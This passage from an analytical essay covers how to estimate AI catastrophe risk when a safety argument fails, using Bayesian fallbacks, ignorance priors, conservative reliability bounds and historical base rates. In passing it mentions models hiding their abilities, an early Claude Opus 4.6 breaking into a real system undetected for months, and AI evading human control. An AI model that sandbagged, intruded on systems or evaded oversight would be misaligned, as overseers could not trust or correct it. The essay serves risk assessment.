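All the quantities on the right must date from the same moment, before the analyst has examined the argument. P(X) is the pre-argument estimate, and P(A) is the probability the analyst then gave to the argument being sound. Suppose the analyst put the risk at 5%, gave the argument a 60% chance of being sound, and thought the risk would be 0.1% if it was. The fallback is then:

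P(X|¬A) = (5% − 0.1% × 60%) / 40% = 4.94% / 40% ≈ 12.4%

This is about two and a half times the figure from simple reversion. The fallback always exceeds P(X) when P(X|A) is below P(X), because P(X) is a weighted average of the two conditional risks, and if one of them is below the average the other must be above it. The gap between the fallback and the earlier estimate is:

P(X|¬A) − P(X) = [P(A) / P(¬A)] × [P(X) − P(X|A)]

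The more confident the analyst was that the argument would be sound, the larger the gap. With the other two numbers unchanged, the fallback varies as follows:

| P(A), before examining the argument | Fallback, P(X\|¬A) |
|---|---|
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 60% | 12.4% |
| 90% | 49.1% |
| 99% | impossible (490%) |

In the last row, the analyst's beliefs contradict each other. Someone who is 99% sure that the argument is sound, and thinks that a sound argument would mean a risk of 0.1%, can't put the total risk above about 1.1%. An analyst who gets an impossible answer has to revise at least one of the three numbers before using any of them. The 49% fallback in the 90% row is possible, but an analyst who finds it absurd should also reconsider the inputs.

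Now suppose the analyst in the 60% row reads the argument and becomes 95% confident that it is sound. If nothing else changes, the risk estimate falls from 5% to about 0.7%. A reviewer then finds a serious flaw. Simple reversion would return the estimate to 5%, but the fallback is still 12.4%, because reading the argument changed the analyst's estimate of how likely it was to fail, not of how dangerous the system would be if it did.

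A model's failure can be evidence that the hazard is greater than the model predicted. Ord and colleagues describe the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which its designers expected to yield 4–8 megatons. The designers had overlooked the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the explosion's energy, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons. Anyone who had learned before the test that the model left out a reaction would have had reason to expect a larger blast, as well as to be less sure of the prediction.

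### Failures that are uninformative about the danger

Some failures would be equally likely whether or not the system was dangerous. If F is a particular failure, Bayes' theorem gives:

P(X|F) = P(X) × P(F|X) / P(F)

When F is equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming, P(F|X) equals P(F), the fraction is 1 and the estimate stays at P(X). A copying error is one example. Ord and colleagues mention in a footnote that a later critic found mistakes in the risk probabilities stated in different versions of a paper on collider safety, which may have been only typesetting errors. A misprint in that paper would have no bearing on whether particle collisions are dangerous.

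Most such errors can be corrected. But if a laboratory has mixed up the files from two models and can't work out which results belong to which, the argument can't be used, and returning to the earlier estimate of 5% is correct. A series of copying errors that all made the system look safer would be different, because it might indicate that someone wanted that result.

The 12.4% figure averages over both kinds of failure, as in the earlier formula for combining failure modes. Suppose that 10 of the 40 percentage points of P(¬A) were for clerical failures, which leave the risk at 5%. The risk for the other 30 points, which are for substantive failures, must then be about 14.8% to give an average of 12.4%. The analyst should return to 5% if the flaw turns out to be clerical and move to 14.8% if it turns out to be substantive.

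### Adding back the surviving evidence

Evidence that still holds after the argument fails, such as the record of public use that METR relied on for Opus 4.6, can change the estimate. The simplest way to apply it is with odds, the probability of catastrophe divided by the probability of no catastrophe. *Rationality and Objectivity in Science* (Salmon, 1990) gives the general rule that the ratio between the probabilities of two hypotheses after some evidence is their earlier ratio multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities of that evidence under each hypothesis.

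A 5% risk is odds of 1 to 19. If the surviving evidence is four times as likely when the system is safe as when it is headed for catastrophe, the odds become 1 to 76, or a probability of about 1.3%. Starting from the 12.4% fallback, the same evidence gives about 3.4%. The two results differ, so the analyst still has to decide whether the argument's failure was informative.

The factor of four has to be valid given that the argument failed. If the argument failed because the model can hide its abilities, the factor for a clean record may be close to 1.

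The analyst should also avoid counting evidence twice. *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2015) states the standard rule that evidence someone has already taken into account cannot change their probabilities again. If the analyst's 5% already reflected the clean record, it would have been about 17.4% without that record, and applying the factor of four again would wrongly lower it to 1.3%. Double counting is easy when the earlier estimate was an overall impression, because the analyst may not remember which facts went into it.

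The opposite mistake is to throw away good evidence along with the bad argument. The philosopher Thomas Kelly raised this as an objection to Independence. He imagined evidence that supports a 20% probability, one person who reads it correctly, and an equally reliable person who misreads it as supporting 80%. If both move to 50% after comparing notes, the original evidence no longer seems to affect their estimates. Christensen replied that Independence governs only the response to the disagreement. The person who misread the evidence still has a separate duty to read it properly. Similarly, an analyst who has given up a safety argument should reassess what its raw results support.

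### Missing and outdated estimates

These calculations require an earlier estimate, and often nobody wrote one down. Christensen says that real people don't remember all their previous degrees of confidence and aren't certain of the ones they do remember. An analyst who never formed an estimate must start from something else, such as an ignorance prior.

Reconstructing an estimate afterwards is unreliable because of hindsight bias, the tendency to remember expecting whatever turned out to be the case. An analyst who has just seen a safety argument fail may remember being more worried than they were, while one who believed for a year that the system was safe may remember always having thought so. Analysts will find the size of the error hard to judge because the distorted memory feels like any other.

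A written estimate may have been made for a weaker system. An estimate from before Opus 4.6 was released would have reflected what people then expected AI models to be able to do. If an argument about the more capable models of July 2026 failed, returning to that estimate would mean ignoring the growth in capability, which doesn't depend on the failed argument.

The estimate may also have assumed that somebody would find a good safety argument. Suppose a forecaster gave an 80% chance that developers would have a sound argument before deploying a powerful system, with a 1% risk if they did and a 21% risk if they didn't. The overall forecast is 5%. If developers deploy the system without a sound argument, the risk estimate is 21%, though the forecaster may have published only the 5%. Developers may still find a sound argument after one fails. If the forecaster gives them an even chance of doing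 so before deployment, the estimate is 11%.

### Hypotheses that nobody has formulated

Even a careful, recent estimate is hard to update on the surviving evidence, because the analyst has to say how likely that evidence would be if the argument were unsound. "Unsound" covers every possible flaw, including those nobody has thought of. Philosophers of probability call this kind of hypothesis a catch-all, like "some disease not yet known" at the end of a doctor's list of possible causes.

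In a discussion published in 1962 and reprinted as *The “catch-all” factor* (2015), George Barnard objected to his fellow statistician Leonard Savage that probabilities add up to one only if the list of hypotheses is complete, and that scientists can never list every hypothesis that might explain their data. Savage answered that they can always complete the list by adding "something else". He admitted that the probability of any particular observation given "something else" would be "particularly vague", but thought the method workable as long as one could honestly regard "something else" as rather improbable.

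Barnard asked what the probability is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", meaning a hypothesis not on the list, and answered that nobody knows. Another participant, Dennis Lindley, proposed setting aside a small probability, ε, for that case and calculating as if one of the listed hypotheses were true. Barnard pointed out that the only thing making this probability small was the convention of using ε for small numbers.

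Savage's condition is especially hard to meet after a safety argument has failed for unknown reasons. An analyst can't treat "something else" as improbable when something outside the argument's assumptions has apparently just happened.

Salmon called the likelihood of evidence on the catch-all "totally intractable", because estimating it would mean guessing the future history of science. He proposed comparing only definite theories with one another. The catch-all term cancels out of the ratio between two theories, so a scientist choosing between them does not need to estimate it. But a risk analyst needs the total probability of catastrophe, including by routes nobody has described, and comparing two known possibilities does not provide that.

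Wenmackers and Romeijn give an example of how badly a comparison between hypotheses can mislead. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for *Salmonella*. She assumes that a dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and 20% if it doesn't. All five tests are positive. This result is 3.2 million times more likely if the kitchen is careless, so the case looks settled if these are the only two hypotheses. But five positives would be very unlikely even in a careless kitchen, at about 1 in 3,000, and the inspector begins to wonder whether her test strips are contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she had given contamination a probability of 1% at the start, and divided the rest equally between the other two hypotheses, that probability would now be about 98%.

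They propose giving the catch-all an unspecified probability and likelihood, and carrying both through the calculation as unknowns. When someone formulates a new hypothesis, it takes its probability from the catch-all, and the ratios between the old hypotheses stay the same. A later paper, *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, showed that this scheme loses a standard guarantee that beliefs will eventually settle on the true hypothesis, and offered a version that keeps a form of that guarantee. In both versions, the catch-all has no definite value until someone supplies one.

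The unknown terms turn the risk estimate into a range. Suppose the hypotheses an analyst can describe imply a 1.3% risk given the surviving evidence, and the analyst leaves a 5% probability for everything else. The total risk is then between about 1.2%, if none of the undescribed possibilities leads to catastrophe, and about 6.2%, if all of them do. The analyst can narrow the range by describing more ways the argument could fail, since each one then gets its own likelihood.

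### Recording the estimate in advance

Many of the practical faults would disappear if analysts wrote down their estimates before reading a safety argument. A useful record would state the date, system, event and period, so that later readers could tell whether the estimate still applied. It would list the evidence behind the estimate, to prevent double counting. It would also give P(A) and P(X|A), so that anyone could calculate the fallback. Recording P(X|¬A) itself would be better still, because people asked directly about the case where the argument fails may notice that their other numbers are inconsistent.

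Such a record also helps with the problem of the drugged juror. Christensen considers a scientist who learns that a drug may have impaired their reasoning. He grants that a perfect and fully trusted memory of their earlier degrees of confidence might restore their trust in a conclusion. No real person has such a memory, and he adds that the drug might distort memory too. A dated document comes closer. If, before they had any stake in the result, the analyst wrote down how they would interpret a particular test failure, they can check their present judgment against it.

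Writing down a careless guess does not improve it, and a record about one model needs revising when a more capable model replaces it. Analysts also cannot record in advance how they would respond to a flaw they haven't imagined.

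## Starting from ignorance or assuming the worst

An analyst with no earlier estimate can start from a rule that requires no information about the risk. The simplest such rule is the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor one. With two outcomes, catastrophe and no catastrophe, the fallback estimate is 1/2.

If every listed outcome gets the same probability, two analysts with the same information can reach different fallback estimates by listing the outcomes differently. One analyst lists no harm, minor harm, serious harm and catastrophe. Each gets a probability of 1/4, so the fallback estimate of catastrophe is 25%. The other lists "no catastrophe" and three kinds of catastrophe, caused by accident, by misuse and by a misaligned system. Each outcome still gets 1/4, but three of the four are catastrophes, so the estimate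 is 75%.

### Bertrand's chord

Choosing the list more carefully does not always help. In 1888 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the edge. He asked how likely it is that a random chord, a straight line joining two points on the circle, is longer than the triangle's side. He gave three answers, each from a different way of picking the chord:

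- **1/3.** Pick both ends at random on the circle, and turn the triangle so that one corner sits at one end. The chord is longer than the side only if its other end falls on the opposite third of the circle.
- **1/2.** Pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles. The chord is longer only if the point is on the inner half of the radius.
- **1/4.** Pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. The chord is longer only if the midpoint falls in a central circle of half the radius, which covers a quarter of the area.

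Each method follows the principle by treating a set of possibilities as equally likely. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that the principle gives no basis for choosing between the methods. For a random chord, the principle requires only that rotating the circle makes no difference, and any probability from 0 to 1 meets that requirement.

The physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to rescue the principle of indifference by applying it to everything Bertrand's problem leaves open, such as the circle's size and position. But Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, derived all three of Bertrand's answers from the symmetries Jaynes had used. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014) defends the principle by arguing that the problem has a unique answer once it is unambiguous and indifference is applied where the random choice happens.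 That may resolve the paradox for chords, since anyone drawing one has to use some physical procedure, but nobody has a comparable description of the process that produces AI catastrophes.

Risk estimates have the same problem. An analyst who treats every risk from 0% to 100% as equally likely gets an average of 50%. Another analyst might treat each order of magnitude as equally likely, so that a risk between 10% and 100% is as likely as one between 1% and 10%, and so on down to one in a billion. That analyst gets an average of about 4.8%, or about 11% if the scale stops at one in 10,000.

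### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys version

Ignorance priors are more useful when there are some past cases to count. If a catastrophe occurred in s of n past cases, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives the probability of one in the next case as:

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from treating every value of the unknown chance as equally likely before looking at the record. In effect it adds two imaginary cases, one with a catastrophe and one without. A version based on the work of the statistician Harold Jeffreys adds half a case of each kind:

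(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

With no catastrophes in 10 cases, Laplace's rule gives 8.3% and the Jeffreys version 4.5%. With none in 80 cases, they give 1.2% and 0.6%. Laplace's estimate is still nearly twice as high after 80 cases because, when no real catastrophes have occurred, the numerator contains only the imaginary ones each formula adds, which is one for Laplace and half of one for Jeffreys. With no cases at all, both formulas give 1/2.

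Jeffreys chose his prior so that the result would not depend on whether someone expresses the unknown chance as a probability, as odds or on a logarithmic scale. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the analyst still has to decide what counts as a case.

John Maynard Keynes, who named the principle of indifference, saw no justification for Laplace's assumption that all values are equally likely. *An attempt at reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability* (2010) describes this debate as dated, because statisticians now regard such priors as reference tools for handling data, not as truths about the world. According to *Probability and Measurement Uncertainty in Physics*, the abuse of indifference in problems such as whether the sun will rise tomorrow damaged the reputation of Bayesian methods in the late nineteenth century. Counting past sunrises ignores everything people know about the solar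 system. An analyst who only counts past AI models makes the same mistake if evidence about the system in question survives the failed argument.

### Years, models and inventions

Imagine an industry that has operated for 10 years and released 80 AI models without a catastrophe. Laplace's rule gives an 8.3% chance of a catastrophe in the next year if we count years, and a 1.2% chance of one from the next model if we count models.

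Much of this difference disappears once both figures cover the same period. After n clean cases, Laplace's assumptions imply that the chance of at least one catastrophe in the next m cases is m / (n + m + 1). If the industry releases eight models next year, as it has on average, the model count gives 8/89, or 9.0%, which is close to the 8.3% from counting years. But if it releases 40 models, the model count gives 33%, while the year count still gives 8.3%. Laplace's rule doesn't determine whether the danger comes with each new model or with time, so the analyst has to decide.

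Counting inventions instead of years changes the result much more. If the analyst treats AI as one invention and compares it with 80 earlier ones, none of which caused a catastrophe, the estimated chance that AI ever causes one is 1.2%. Counting years gives 10/21, or 48%, for the next decade alone.

Both formulas also assume that every case has the same unknown chance of catastrophe. If each model is more capable than the last, the early models are weak evidence about the next one, and 80 cases without a catastrophe may count as far fewer.

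### Why survival is weak evidence

A count of past extinctions is also limited because nobody would be left to record a human extinction, so any observer will find zero, whatever the true risk.

If 1,000 inhabited planets each had a 50% chance of extinction every century, about one would be left after ten centuries. Its historians would see ten centuries without extinction, apply Laplace's rule and put the risk for the next century at 8.3%, when it is actually 50%. Their arithmetic would be correct, but only historians on a surviving planet can do this calculation, so their record would show no extinction however high the risk was.

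Tegmark and Bostrom raised this point about the collider safety argument. To get around it, they used how late the earth formed compared with other planets, which is evidence that survival doesn't distort in the same way. If planets were often destroyed, most observers would find themselves on ones that formed early. The size of the correction is contested, because one can also argue that a person is more likely to exist at all in a universe where planets usually survive.

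The problem is smaller for catastrophes that leave survivors. A catastrophe that killed 15% of people would be in the history books, so its absence from a given period is evidence about the risk. The record is least informative about dangers that would probably kill everyone if they killed anyone. Ord and colleagues suggest a partial remedy: checking whether a risk estimate also predicts the right number of smaller, more common disasters. For AI, that would mean comparing the estimate with the record of lesser incidents.

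### Ignorance as a range

Some philosophers and statisticians object to representing ignorance with any single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the example of estimating the chance that global mean surface temperature will have risen by more than four degrees by 2080. If someone answers 0.75, it is hard to justify that number over 0.75001 or 0.7497. The statistician I. J. Good, quoted in the encyclopedia's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities*, thought that most subjective probabilities belong only to an interval of values.

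An analyst who knows nothing about what happens if a safety argument fails can give the fallback as the whole interval from 0 to 1. The risk floor is the fallback times P(¬A), the probability that the argument is unsound, so it can lie anywhere from 0 to P(¬A). If P(¬A) is 5%, the floor is between 0 and 5%. This avoids the problem with lists of outcomes, since the interval is the same whether the analyst names two outcomes or four. The philosopher Seamus Bradley argues more generally that rational degrees of belief should not change with irrelevant differences in how someone presents a problem, and that some imprecise probabilities meet this standard better than ordinary ones.

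However, an analyst who starts from the whole interval can't learn from evidence. Suppose new evidence is four times as likely if the system is safe as if it is headed for catastrophe. A 50% starting probability of catastrophe falls to 20%, but one of 99.99% falls only to 99.96%. Since the interval contains starting points arbitrarily close to 1, the range after the evidence still runs from 0 to 1. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* attributes this objection to Roger White and Aron Vallinder, and describes people who reason this way as "stuck in a state of ambivalence".

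A narrower starting interval solves the problem. If the analyst starts with 0.1% to 20%, the same evidence moves the range to about 0.03% to 5.9%. But the analyst needs a reason to exclude values outside the starting interval, and someone with such a reason isn't totally ignorant. In practice, the interval from 0 to 1 is most useful for reporting that work on the fallback has not started.

### The worst-case fallback in safety engineering

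A floor between 0 and 5% is little help to a regulator who has to approve or refuse a system. Safety engineers often use the top of the range, which amounts to the worst-case fallback, P(X|¬A) = 1. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright made this assumption to derive their bound.

*Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) traces the practical problem to the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear reactor, in the early 1990s. The software in the reactor's main protection system was originally supposed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times it was needed. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence justified enough confidence in this figure. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because engineers could claim higher reliability for a simpler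 backup system. At one stage, people seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of the stricter figure, they could treat the looser one as certain.

To test that reasoning, Bishop and colleagues considered an expert who will say only that the probability of failure is at most y, with doubt x about that claim. Many sets of beliefs fit this statement. In the most pessimistic, the failure probability is exactly y if the claim is true and 1 if it is false, which gives the same bound as before, x + y − xy.

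If an expert is 95% confident in a claim of 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.05 + 0.0001 − 0.000005, or just over 5%. A stronger claim of 1 in 1,000,000, held with the same confidence, leaves the bound at 5% to three decimal places, because the bound can never be smaller than the expert's doubt. To treat 1 in 1,000 as certain, as at Sizewell, the expert would need 99.91% confidence in the 1 in 10,000 figure. Bishop and colleagues considered the bound too conservative to be useful by itself.

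It falls quickly once the system has worked a few times. For a claim that the system fails at most once in 2,000 uses, they calculated these bounds:

| Uses without failure | Expert 95% confident | Expert 99% confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.05% | 1.05% |
| 1 | 1.33% | 0.30% |
| 10 | 0.23% | 0.085% |
| 100 | 0.069% | 0.054% |
| 1,000 | 0.052% | 0.050% |

A single success greatly lowers the bound because it rules out the possibility that the system always fails. But no number of successes brings the bound below the original claim of 0.05% unless the expert also assigns some probability to the system having no faults. If that probability is 50%, the bound after 1,000 successes is about 0.019%.

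These improvements require that past uses resemble future ones and that somebody notices every failure. Neither is safe to assume for AI. Anthropic took about seven months to discover that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system, and until then the test would have counted as a success. The uses that matter most, in which a highly capable model has a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, may not have happened yet. An analyst concerned with catastrophe is therefore often limited to estimates near the top row of the table.

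Engineers now call this family of methods conservative Bayesian inference. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) answers the complaint that the methods' results are too gloomy by pointing out that they can only be as conservative as the assessor's beliefs and observations allow. A gloomy result identifies a possibility that the evidence hasn't excluded. The paper also considers what to do when a system fails a test and engineers fix the fault. Keeping the failure and the earlier successes in the record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, is more cautious than restarting the count of successes from zero, contrary to a common belief.

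### Johnson's ceiling on collider risk

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Eric Johnson (2016) reached a similar bound for the Large Hadron Collider when he asked how a court should treat a claim that the machine might create a black hole and destroy the earth. A co-author of the main safety paper had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Johnson used error rates from published science, including those that Ord and colleagues had collected, to suggest a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that the safety assessment was wrong. That chance makes up nearly all of the upper bound on the risk, which is therefore between 1% and 10%.

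The history of the safety argument somewhat supports a doubt of that size. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could produce a black hole. Two teams showed in 2001 that the new collider might. CERN then argued that any black holes would evaporate, but stopped relying on this argument after a prominent physicist questioned the theory behind it in 2004. A new argument, based partly on observations of dense stars called white dwarfs, followed in 2008.

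Yet the same history is a reason not to assume that catastrophe is certain. Each time an argument for safety failed, physicists found another, and nobody found good evidence that the collider was dangerous. Johnson himself says that a mistaken assessment would not necessarily mean the machine is dangerous. The error rates are also a rough guide, since many errors in published statistics are rounding errors that would not affect a conclusion about safety. The collider's years of operation without disaster don't settle the question, because for a risk of this kind they are subject to the survivorship problem.

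### Residual doubts about AI systems

Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, applies worst-case reasoning to individual objections instead of the whole argument. Bloomfield and Rushby, who created the method, allow a safety case to contain residual doubts, known objections that nobody has fully removed. For each one, the developer has to show that the chance of having wrongly dismissed it, combined with its worst possible consequences, is below a threshold for concern. Small doubts can also add up, so ten minor warnings that need human review might be acceptable where 100 would not be.

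Barrett and colleagues tried this on an AI system that might help someone carry out a new kind of cyberattack. Nobody can test a model for an attack nobody has thought of, so the safety case relied on watching for such attacks after release and taking the system offline within seven days. They supposed that some doubt remained about whether the monitoring would work quickly enough. Assurance 2.0 then requires assessing how likely and how harmful a missed attack would be, but the attack is unknown, which is why the safety case relied on monitoring. Barrett and colleagues suggested emphasizing resilience more, so that safety would depend less on predicting the attack.

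They also assigned illustrative confidence levels to the three steps: 48% for detecting the attack, 81% for revising the safety case and 56% for taking the system offline. The more cautious method adds the doubts about each step, which total 115% and leave no confidence that all three would succeed. Multiplying the confidences gives 22%, or a 78% doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby later showed that multiplication is exact here, because the confidence in each step already assumes that the earlier ones worked. Even so, a 78% doubt makes the worst-case fallback nearly useless, because it implies only that the risk is no more than about 78%.

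### Bounds and best estimates

The worst-case figure is an upper bound, the highest risk consistent with what the analyst has said, while a best estimate is the probability the analyst believes. In Johnson's example, a bound of one in a billion doesn't mean the event should happen about once in a billion trials, because the true risk might be far lower.

Starting from ignorance and assuming the worst give different figures for the same clean test record. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the standard upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure as 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n), where c is the required confidence. *R-BED* notes that this bound is not a measurement of the rate. At 95% confidence, it takes 29 clean trials to bound the failure rate below 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. After 10 clean trials, the bound is about 26%, while Laplace's rule gives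 an estimate of 8.3%.

A bound is the right way to decide whether the evidence is good enough to proceed. If the risk would be tolerable even in the worst case, nobody needs a better estimate. Johnson thinks a court can reasonably use a bound instead of a probability, particularly when the benefits of an experiment are vague. But a high bound is not evidence of danger, and bounds are poor for comparing systems. Suppose one AI system manages a warehouse's stock and another runs a laboratory able to make viruses, and each system's safety argument has a 5% chance of being flawed. The worst-case fallback implies a risk of about 5% for both, although almost anyone would rather the argument failed for the warehouse system.

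Treating a bound as an ordinary annual probability can also greatly exaggerate the risk. Suppose an argument puts the risk at no more than 1 in 10,000 per year, and there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound. The worst-case bound for one year is about 5%. If the analyst treats this as a fresh 5% risk every year, the chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 40%. But the same argument covers all ten years, and it is either sound or not. If it is unsound, the worst case is a catastrophe in the first year. If it is sound, the risk over ten years is at most about 0.1%. The correct ten-year bound is therefore about 5.1%. Bishop and colleagues warn more generally that assumptions which are conservative for one measure may not be conservative for another.

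### The pencil objection

If doubt about an argument is enough to create a serious risk, it might seem that nobody should do anything. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, because no one can prove with certainty that doing so won't destroy the world.

The objection is hard to answer whether the fallback assumes ignorance or the worst case. Suppose someone is 99.9999% sure of the argument that dropping a pencil is harmless. Under the worst-case fallback, each drop has up to a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, or about 8,000 expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. If ignorance instead means even odds between killing everyone and killing no one when the argument fails, the estimate is half that, which is no more sensible.

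Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a falling pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to do so. The expected losses from the two actions cancel, and the person can ignore them. This is a good answer for pencils because it compares two actions, which the worst-case calculation above did not do.

The reply does not extend to every feared technology. Physicists had published theories on which the collider in particular, because of its unusual energy, might produce black holes, and switching it off would not create the same danger. Johnson describes how a physicist dismissed worries about the collider by saying there was also a minuscule probability that it would make dragons that might eat people. Quantum mechanics does give almost any event a tiny chance of happening, but as Johnson points out, the critics' worry was more specific.

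AI is more like the collider than the pencil. Developers write safety arguments because they can describe how a model might help someone make a weapon or might evade human control. Withholding a model could also cause serious harm, for example if it would have helped defend against attacks, but there is no reason to expect that harm to offset the risk exactly. An analyst has to estimate both, which takes evidence about how such dangers have turned out before.

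## Using base rates from past cases

To use a base rate as a fallback estimate, an analyst chooses a reference class of similar past cases, counts the cases and their outcomes, adjusts the resulting rate for known differences from the present case, and states what the class leaves out.

The Space Shuttle is a good example because its base rate can be compared with what happened later. Its launch depended on two solid-fuel boosters, and in 1986 a booster failure destroyed Challenger and killed its crew. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, describes how a range safety officer had estimated the boosters' reliability from earlier rocket flights. Out of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Some of these failures occurred on early flights of new designs, whose faults engineers then fixed,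 so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets. He thought special care over parts and inspection might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000. With two boosters, the Shuttle's failure rate per flight was double the rate per rocket.

At 1 in 100 per booster, NASA would have expected to lose two or three Shuttles to booster failures over the program's 135 flights. It lost one, so this crude base rate was too high by a factor of about three. NASA's managers had put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew, from any cause, at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Feynman pointed out that at this rate NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two in all, which is about 1,500 times the managers' rate.

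The booster rate also covered only booster failures. The second shuttle loss, of Columbia in 2003, happened because insulating foam from the external tank had punctured a wing. An analyst who used the booster rate as the total risk would have missed this kind of accident.

### The reference class problem

NASA officials objected to comparing the Shuttle with earlier rockets that had carried no crew. For a crewed vehicle, they argued, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. He also noticed that the officials cited the high success rate of earlier crewed flights. Both sides were therefore using past cases, but they disagreed about which ones were comparable to the Shuttle.

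Any event belongs to many classes, the outcome has a different frequency in each, and the frequencies alone don't determine which one to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. More data doesn't solve it, because every rate can be accurate for its own class. A narrower class usually resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer cases. The narrowest class contains only the system in question, which has not yet caused a catastrophe or been shown to be safe.

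Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that the problem also affects accounts of probability that don't define it as frequency, at least those informative enough to guide decisions. Part of his answer is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of losing a Shuttle given that it is a rocket can then differ from the chance given that it is a crewed vehicle, without contradiction. Hájek concedes that people must still work out which of these probabilities to act on.

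### Freitas-Groff's estimates

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for catastrophe from superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI more capable than people at nearly everything. The method draws support from research suggesting that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. Freitas-Groff presented the results as such starting points and called the exercise rough.

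The main outcome was human extinction, which is much narrower than a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people. For each class, Freitas-Groff gathered several estimates and averaged them, over ten years, over fifty years and per event. Estimates counted equally by default, with less weight for those that largely repeated one another and some further adjustments by intuition. The fifty-year results were:

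| Reference class | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest and highest estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.69% | 0.52% | 0 to 67% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% | 0 to 0.056% |
| Threatening inventions | 3.94% | 2.78% | 0.61% to 6.33% |
| AI incidents to date | 0.07% | 0.14% | 0 to 0.10% |
| Product defects | 2.29% | 0.06% | 0.00000002% to 58.5% |

**Newly dominant species.** This class received the most weight. AGI is treated as a new and more intelligent species, and the base rate is how often such species have wiped out others. About half of all species of megafauna, the largest land animals, died out after humans arrived, which gives a rate of 50%. But other apes are also intelligent, and Freitas-Groff knew of none that had driven another species extinct. Averaging over the eight species of great ape reduces the rate to 6.25%, and averaging over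 450 species of primate reduces it to 0.11%. The rate therefore depends heavily on which animals count as intelligent.

The fifty-year figure also depends on how fast AGI would act. Freitas-Groff gave equal weight to two assumptions. If AGI acted at the pace of a biological species, extinctions like those humans have caused would take far longer than fifty years. If its pace depended on how much computation it could perform, fifty years would be enough time for it to match everything humans have done to other species.

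**Known extinction threats** include asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and biological attacks. Freitas-Groff restricted the class to threats that had a mainly empirical risk estimate, and expected the result to be too low for AGI. Killing everyone by accident is difficult, but a system pursuing a goal could keep trying.

**Threatening inventions.** Freitas-Groff searched a list of historical inventions for those that might once have seemed capable of causing extinction. None caused it, so the rate comes from the Jeffreys formula and depends heavily on how one counts inventions. Counting broad categories gives a ten-year risk of 4.5%, while one way of counting individual inventions gives 0.5%. Freitas-Groff suggested treating these figures as upper bounds because they leave out everything else people know, including how long humanity has survived.

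**AI incidents.** Freitas-Groff fitted curves to the deaths recorded in a database of AI incidents and extended them to eight billion deaths to estimate the annual probability of extinction. Nine of the twelve curves gave a probability of zero. The other three, which allow for rare, enormous events, gave between about 1 in 43,000 and 1 in 10,000. None of the curves passed a statistical test of fit, and Freitas-Groff considered AI incidents uninformative about extinction. The data predate the cases in which Claude models broke into real systems.

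The highest estimate based on product defects is the share of car models recalled within fifty years, and the lowest are chances of dying from a defective product. Freitas-Groff found this reference class almost as uninformative as AI incidents, because it is unclear what kind of car or drug defect corresponds to an AI catastrophe.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The highest estimate for AI incidents is lower than the geometric mean, which is impossible. It matches the ten-year maximum, so it was probably copied from there. The fifty-year mean for species is 8.24% in the detailed section but 6.69% elsewhere. Neither discrepancy matters much compared with the differences between classes.

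### Arithmetic and geometric means

The choice of average has a large effect on the species class. A few high estimates dominate an arithmetic mean. A geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n estimates, gives low estimates much more influence. Freitas-Groff took the geometric mean of the odds instead of the probabilities. For the three megafauna rates of 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, the arithmetic mean is about 19% and the geometric mean about 4%. Over the whole class, switching from the arithmetic to the geometric mean cuts the rate from 6.69% to 0.52%, a factor of nearly 13.

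A single zero would make a geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff first replaced zeros with the next-lowest estimate. This is why the geometric mean for AI incidents, where most estimates are zero, is higher than the arithmetic mean.

If an analyst believes one of the rates is correct but doesn't know which, the arithmetic mean is the right choice, because it follows from the law of total probability. A 10% chance that the true rate is 50% adds five percentage points to the risk, however low the other rates are. The geometric mean makes more sense for several noisy measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. The megafauna rates are closer to the first case, because they come from different views about which comparison is relevant.

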